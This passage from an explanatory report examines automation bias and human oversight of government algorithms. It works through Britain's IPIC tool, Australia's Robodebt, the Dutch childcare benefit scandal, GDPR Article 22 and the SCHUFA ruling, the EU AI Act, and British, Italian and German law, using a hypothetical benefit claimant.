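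The longer period for changing a rejection is harder to interpret. It might make a rejection feel provisional, because a manager could still ask the caseworker to reverse it. The reason might also be practical, if an accepted recommendation quickly becomes the basis for further work.

### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office set out its position to the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, during a dispute over a request for IPIC documents. According to ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it gave these answers:

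- IPIC only makes recommendations, and the Home Office encourages staff to reject those they consider inappropriate.
- Staff have no targets for how many recommendations to accept or reject.
- Accepting a recommendation does not set the action in motion. A caseworker still has to enter it in the main casework system.
- A member of staff reviews every recommendation before a decision that would affect a migrant.

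None of this contradicts the charity's account. A manager can encourage rejections and still require a reason for each one. The absence of targets matters, because a target for acceptances would have pushed staff much harder, but a backlog can still pressure them to take the quicker option.

The third answer complicates the comparison of effort, because accepting a recommendation also leads to work. Accepting adds almost no work for a caseworker who wants to take the proposed action, since they would have had to enter it anyway. A caseworker who doubts the recommendation has to either write an explanation now or accept without following up. If caseworkers often accept without following up, the acceptance rate will exaggerate the tool's influence.

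The Home Office also said that it checks its data and rules every year using a random sample. This check could find a rule that picks out the wrong people. It would show whether caseworkers notice wrong recommendations only if someone also reviewed the recommendations they had accepted.

Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC recommends. According to Privacy International, the training materials refer to recommendations about returns, bail conditions and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office replied that IPIC never recommends granting or refusing an application or bail, and only proposes which case a caseworker should take forward. Both accounts may be true, since software could flag somebody's bail conditions for review without proposing what they should be. But being near the top of a list for removal action is serious for the person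 concerned, even if a human makes every later decision.

The regulator accepted the Home Office's explanation and let it keep the remaining redactions, because publishing the redacted text could help people evade immigration controls. He had to decide what the Home Office could withhold, so he relied on its statements and the manuals and did not test how caseworkers behave. His acceptance of the explanation is weak evidence that the caseworkers' review is more than a formality.

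The dispute has since moved to data protection law. On 18 August 2025 the charity asked the same regulator to examine IPIC and a second tool, concerning electronic monitoring. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' data, some of it sensitive. It is unclear whether the Home Office has changed the rule on explanations since it released the manuals.

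### Robodebt: a calculation with little human review

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when software replaces nearly all the officials who might have deferred to it. From 2015 to 2019 the government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If a man earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits, the software assigned him 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which he had earned nothing. He therefore appeared to have hidden income while on benefits.

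Staff had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt largely removed that work and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt.

Training officials to resist automation bias would have done little for this man, because officials seldom examined cases like his before the demand went out. A caseworker with time to look at his payslips might have spotted the mistake. But restoring human review would not have made the method lawful, and a reviewer told to treat the average as proof would have confirmed the debt.

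### What inquiries can miss

Inquiries follow disasters, so they rarely examine offices where similar software did little damage. The Dutch model offers a partial comparison because it also scored rent benefit claims. The scandal arose over childcare benefit, which suggests that the model alone did not cause it. But the data protection authority and the parliamentary committee looked only at childcare benefit, so evidence of harm to tenants may be missing partly because fewer people looked for it.

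The figure of 79,000 reviews also does not measure how well the reviewers judged. It includes parents and tenants whom a reviewer cleared within weeks. Testing whether reviewers deferred to the selection would require comparing their findings with those on randomly selected claims of the same kind. The department had reviewed some random claims to train the model, so it may once have had the data for this comparison.

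In August 2013 officials sent the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, a memo warning that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had not known that advertised "free childcare" broke the rules. The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The memo did not include the number of parents affected, and Asscher's colleagues were under pressure over benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang. These circumstances may explain why he failed to act, but they do not show that he was right not to.

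Witnesses also have reasons to shift blame. Under oath, the former state secretary Frans Weekers said he had not known that the department stopped parents' payments en masse. Asscher said he had not realised what he was approving when he agreed to an anti-fraud project. Both statements may be true, since the committee found that information was poorly shared within and between ministries. They also shift responsibility to lower-ranking officials, whose accounts the inquiry largely did not hear.

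The committee's remit did not cover the role of lower-ranking officials. This leaves a serious gap in explaining why a reviewer reclaimed 10,000 euros over a shortfall of 200 euros. She may have trusted the selection, feared her manager, believed the law left her no choice or agreed with the policy. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, acknowledged that the emphasis on a hard line may have made staff feel they could cross boundaries, but he was guessing at their motives.

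Written records from the time are better evidence than recollections, but they also have gaps. The tax authority said it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016, because nobody had documented the model's earlier training. One employee had deleted his searches of applicants' nationalities, citing data protection rules, so the regulator could not tell how often he had run them or what he had done with the results.

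The tax authority's statements have also needed correcting. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants, but in April 2019 the head of the benefits department admitted that the authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. The same organisation claimed that reviewers never saw a risk score, and the 2022 letter has already weakened that claim.

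A second Dutch inquiry was broader than the first, which, according to the Dutch House of Representatives (2024), had revealed what happened but not how it could have happened. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the new committee concluded those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice", criticised parliament and the press for creating hype, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

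## The law: when a preparatory output counts as the decision, and what the official must do

Dutch reviewers could clear parents whose claims the model had selected, and British caseworkers may reject whatever IPIC recommends. Much of the law on automated decisions depends on whether officials have powers like these. If an official with authority takes part, lawmakers usually treat the decision as human and apply lighter rules. This approach relies on an assumption about how officials use their authority, which research can test.

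In Dora's case, a lawyer would ask whether the software's output was already, in effect, the decision when Halim signed. She would also ask what the law required Halim and the city to do first.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affects them. This includes decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as finances or reliability. Halim's signature seems to put Dora's refusal outside Article 22, because a person took part.

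The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which also decided the IBM case, made this less certain in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

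The Court worked through the three conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score significantly affected applicants.

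The Court concluded that a score is itself a decision if it "plays a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. It rejected the view that the score was merely a preparatory act and that only the bank's refusal was a decision. On that view, OQ could not have demanded information from SCHUFA about the logic of the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not have explained the logic either, because banks generally do not know how the score works.

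In the IBM case, the Court dismissed the greater risk of a fine as a mere consequence of fact, but under Article 22 such a consequence can be enough to make an output a decision. The two rulings are compatible because IBM concerns when a person can ask a court to annul a step in a procedure, while SCHUFA concerns the duties of whoever processes personal data. Dora's score might therefore count as a decision under data protection law even though no court would annul it separately.

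Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the SCHUFA score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might not count as one at a bank that gave it little weight.

Like a low override rate, the finding is a weak measure of influence, because banks might have refused many of the same people anyway. Judges who rely on agreement alone will also treat accurate tools most strictly. If a tool is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, even an official who catches every error will agree with it in "almost all cases".

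### Scores inside a public body

SCHUFA calculated the score and the banks used it, whereas Dora's city does both. The city could argue that the judgment doesn't apply to it, because the Court described the risk of evasion in a situation with three parties. The city also has the model, so it can explain the score to Dora, and the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise.

Dora's lawyer could reply that the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations take part. Laux and Ruschemeier favour a broad reading in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. In their view, an automated output counts as a decision if the final decision rests decisively on it, even if the responsible person has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. The parallel with SCHUFA would be closest if the city bought its scores from an outside company.

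Dora may have a stronger argument about her selection for investigation than about the refusal. Halim opened her file before refusing the claim, but nobody reviewed the ranking that sent it to an investigator and delayed her money. Whether this meets the third condition probably depends on how long the delay lasts. A tenant could lose her home after four months without housing benefit, while a delay of two days would rarely matter. The Dutch childcare model raised the same issue because it put new payments on hold before a reviewer had looked at the claim.

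Article 22 would not necessarily stop the city. It allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that have the person's explicit consent, or that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies would mostly need such a law, and the GDPR's recitals mention monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as one possible purpose for it. According to the CJEU, the law must require sound statistical methods and measures to correct inaccuracies, reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It must also let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

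The wording of the law matters too. The German court had serious doubts about Germany's scoring rule because the rule regulated the use of a score but not its creation. A statute that only allowed caseworkers to "take risk scores into account" might leave Dora's city with the same problem.

Human intervention can help even where officials followed the score so readily that it became the decision. A reviewer who receives a complaint is better placed to check the score than a caseworker approving sixty files a day. Dora's complaint would tell the reviewer what is wrong, which gives him a reason to check, and would point him to the landlord's letter. Claimants who never complain get no such check, and Green argues that many will not know how to ask for one. Green also objects that people can ask for review only after the decision has already harmed them.

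### What the AI Act counts as preparatory

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including assessing who is eligible for essential public benefits. A system can be high-risk without making the decision itself. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of recruitment software that only supports a human recruiter.

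Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
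- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

A tool that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it would be exempt. Under the Act's recitals, preparatory tasks include indexing, searching, translating and linking data to other sources.

Despite this exemption, a system for one of the listed uses is always high-risk if it profiles people, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. A vendor therefore could not exempt Dora's risk score by calling it preparatory, because it profiles her by estimating how likely she is to be overpaid.

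The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are not binding. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants the four conditions for exemption to be read narrowly. A component is not exempt if it is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Freshfields, another law firm, says a component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

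Software also has to meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires that a system infer from its input how to generate an output. Programs that only apply rules written by people generally fall outside it. The table applies these rules to Dora's claim. It is a rough guide, because a different design could change the answer.

| Output | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Register matching by fixed rules | Outside the Act |
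| Risk score from a statistical model | High-risk, because it profiles her |
| Language-model summary of her file | Disputed: the vendor may call it preparatory, but it shapes the decision |
| "Refuse", calculated from fixed income rules | Outside the Act |
| Language-model draft of the refusal letter | Disputed, and more likely to be high-risk if it also chooses the reasons |

The outdated entry for Dora's son came from the matching program, so the Act would regulate her score closely but not the source of the error. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes by simple arithmetic, so the Act probably would not cover a European copy either. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing whether or not it uses AI, and would cover demands for repayment that no official had examined.

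In the European Commission's view, if a vendor presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the product's intended purpose. A line in the terms of service isn't enough to keep the product out of the high-risk class. A city that adapts a general chatbot for decisions about benefits may itself take on a provider's duties.

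Vendors judge for themselves whether the exemption applies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority reviews this judgment before the system goes on sale, and that the exemption's conditions set no standard for what the human decision-maker must do. A tool meant only to support an official can still lead him to rely on it too much, but the Act's rules on human oversight do not apply if the vendor has classed the tool as preparatory.

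These rules are not yet in effect. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already in use generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, but the Commission's draft sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. Until these duties apply, Dora would have to rely mainly on data protection and administrative law.

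### Awareness as a legal duty

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a provider must deliver a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias.

The official's organisation has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should still cover the causes of it that an organisation controls, such as workload. They also argue that a warning in the manual would not meet a provider's duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

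Skitka's training experiment offers some support for a duty to make people aware, at least for errors of commission. Awareness would do little to stop officials from accepting results they know are wrong, as some Polish counsellors reportedly did.

Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think it would usually cost too much to re-enact an office's work as an experiment, so a court would probably depend on experts who examine the office's records. If the log showed that Halim had Dora's file open for 50 seconds, an expert could testify that he had not read its forty pages, but not whether reading them would have changed his mind.

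Sometimes the right outcome is also unclear. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a hiring tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80 percent. The person overseeing the tool may still consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's figure. A court would have to settle what was fair before it could find that she had relied too much on the tool.

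The Act has no matching duty to warn people about ignoring good outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this may be a choice to favour human autonomy and accept some human error. That error can be substantial, as Angelova and colleagues found with bail judges. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers might design systems that encourage too many overrides.

An office that satisfies the AI Act can still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Halim may understand automation bias and have the authority to disagree with the score, but if it still determines what he signs, the SCHUFA reasoning could apply.

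### The British safeguards and the duty to inquire

EU law prohibits, in principle, significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, but Britain's post-Brexit version of the GDPR now generally permits them with safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has given anyone subject to such a decision the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. British law keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

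The Article 22C safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Huq (2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*) notes that this holds even when AI materially influenced the outcome. If Halim worked for a British council and his involvement counted as meaningful, Dora could still use the ordinary appeal, but she would have none of the safeguards available to a person refused by software alone.

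Much therefore depends on what "meaningful" means. Green found no precise definition in the policies he surveyed, but guidance from European and British data protection regulators and other bodies had some common elements. An official should have the authority and competence to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all relevant information instead of depending on the output. The British regulator has also written that a decision stays within the scope of the old Article 22 even if a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Halim has the authority to disagree, but he has little chance of weighing forty pages in four minutes.

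Huq turns to an older duty that applies whether or not the involvement was meaningful. Decision-makers must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock applied this test in a 1970s House of Lords case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools and had to choose pupils for them within a few months. The education secretary thought the council could not do this in time, especially as teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could make a reasonable selection without them.

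Huq argues that an authority that relies on AI should inquire into the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the individual case. How thorough the inquiry must be would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the tool. Dora's city may know that register entries are often old, just as the minister knew about the threat, but it would also need to find out how often an old entry leads to a wrong refusal.

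The city, unlike Halim, can test the scores by comparing them with what happened later in thousands of past claims. A claimant could also prove a failure to inquire by showing that the city has no such study, without having to show what was in Halim's mind.

Courts have kept the duty to inquire narrow, though. In a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority primarily decides which inquiries to make. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if more research would have been sensible. In a later case about migrants whose declared earnings did not match their tax records, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

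The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. He suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because when an authority relies heavily on a tool, information about its reliability may be central to a rational decision. His position is easier for courts to adopt because it needs no new test, but it also leaves the authority more discretion. A city with a single five-year-old study and the Home Office with its yearly check of IPIC might well both meet the standard.

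Huq proposes a way to apply the duty to AI tools but cites no judgment that has done so. His version applies only if AI "materially influences" a decision, so the parties could again dispute whether the score influenced the decision. A city could claim that Halim barely looked at the score, but it would then have to explain why it pays for the scores.

### Italy and Germany

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, developed its rules in cases about teachers. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, and some ended up far from home without learning why. In judgments of 2019 and 2020, the court accepted that authorities may use algorithms, even for discretionary decisions, but set conditions. People must be able to learn how the algorithm works, it must not discriminate, and it must not be the only basis for the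 decision. The process must include a person who can check the automated result and confirm or reject it.

The word "capable" leaves the same gap as before. Halim is capable of rejecting the refusal, and if he claims to have considered doing so, proving otherwise is practically impossible, according to Simoncini. The condition about how the algorithm works may help Dora more, because she can enforce it without knowing what Halim thought. In the teachers' cases, the court treated it as a defect in itself that no one could understand how the ministry had allocated posts.

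Under Article 14 of Italy's AI law (Law 132 of 2025), public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions. The person who decides remains solely responsible for the measures and procedures in which they used it. Public bodies must also make sure that the people concerned can learn how the AI works and trace its use.

Sole responsibility could make officials more careful, although experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Under the Italian rule, officials also cannot excuse themselves by saying that the program decided. But if Halim has to answer for a threshold and a workload he did not choose, the law itself could make him the crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for the system's failures. On a milder reading, the law only prevents responsibility from passing to a machine, and the authority would still be liable because the Italian constitution extends officials'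 civil liability to the state and public bodies.

Under section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A separate rule for social benefits permits full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must then consider relevant facts supplied by the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. Under this rule, the landlord's letter should have been enough to take Dora's claim out of an automatic process.

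The German approach avoids guessing how officials will behave, as long as no official takes part. Once Halim signs, the act is no longer fully automated and these limits do not apply. An authority that wants to use software to settle discretionary decisions therefore has a reason to add a signature. Whether the limits protect anyone then depends again on what the official does before signing.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

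Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches rely on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Officials can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a token signature. When they do use their discretion, they often misjudge which outputs to override, and training and explanations have not reliably fixed this.

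Green's examples include a live facial recognition trial in London, in which police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He acknowledges the opposite result from Allegheny County, where call workers caught many faulty scores. Some later research, such as the child-protection experiment *Better Together*, also counts against his claim. That claim is too broad if it means that officials cannot work well with a tool, but he is right that lawmakers have rarely asked for evidence before assuming that they can.

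Green also objects that oversight rules can make a poor tool acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score (*D*₁ = *D*₀ in the earlier notation). Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and courts have no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. A court could answer that a score is useful for confirming a judge's view, but this would be a modest benefit for a tool with known flaws.

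Oversight rules also shift blame onto lower-ranking staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to give him a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96 percent of the time.

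### Approval before use

Green would make the agency prove its case before it adopts a tool. It would first have to consider whether the use is acceptable at all, since he thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, are wrong however accurate the software. For other tools, the right division of labour depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

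| | Less trustworthy algorithm | Trustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for discretion | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Mainly or only the algorithm |
| Great need for discretion | Only people | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

A tool is "trustworthy" here if independent-minded reviewers could confirm its accuracy and fairness from tests and open documentation, whether or not staff like it. The same office could have tasks in several of these boxes. For example, software can add up Dora's household income, but a person has to judge whether her hardship justifies payment while an investigation continues.

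Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would have to test how well they work together. He suggests quick experiments with lay people to find problems, then tests with the officials who will use the tool, and monitoring once it is in use. The agency would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body before using the tool. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. None of the policies he surveyed required agencies to test how people and the algorithm work together before use.

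The argument would then be about the city's choice of tool rather than how attentive Halim was. This would also name the managers responsible for that choice, including the threshold that no claimant ever sees. But the drawbacks are considerable. A small city may have too few caseworkers for an informative experiment, and officials who know that researchers are watching may take more care than usual. Results also go out of date. Kentucky's judges, for example, drifted back to their old habits within a few years.

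Democratic approval offers only limited protection. Dutch politicians rejected a general hardship clause for childcare benefits and demanded a hard line on fraud, and there is little reason to think the parliament of 2013 would have refused a tool for finding more errors. Elected bodies may be least protective of the groups that such tools select most often. Requiring public approval would at least have forced the tax authority to disclose the nationality indicator before using it.

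### Why keep individual review

Green's evidence shows that an official's signature cannot justify using a bad tool. It does not follow that nobody needs to look at individual cases once the tool is good, and Green does not want to abolish human oversight or leave decisions to autonomous software.

A council could approve the city's software after a careful trial in which 5 percent of its recommendations were wrong. Dora's recommendation would still be among the wrong ones, and the trial would not include the letter from her son's landlord. Somebody needs the power to read that letter and change the result. Courts also expect officials to consider the individual case where the law gives them discretion, and a low average error rate does not meet that requirement.

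The Allegheny and bail studies suggest that individual review is most promising where officials have information that the software lacks. Lawmakers could therefore require officials to read the whole file when a claimant disputes a fact or supplies a document that contradicts a register, as the German rule on social benefits partly does. This would protect more people than a general duty to look at every file if the office never gives officials time to do so.

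Reviewers can also tell an authority about faults that its trial missed. If Halim and his colleagues reported each outdated entry, the city might learn within weeks that its program mishandles households that an adult child has recently left. Without those reports, it would hear about the fault only from claimants who appealed.
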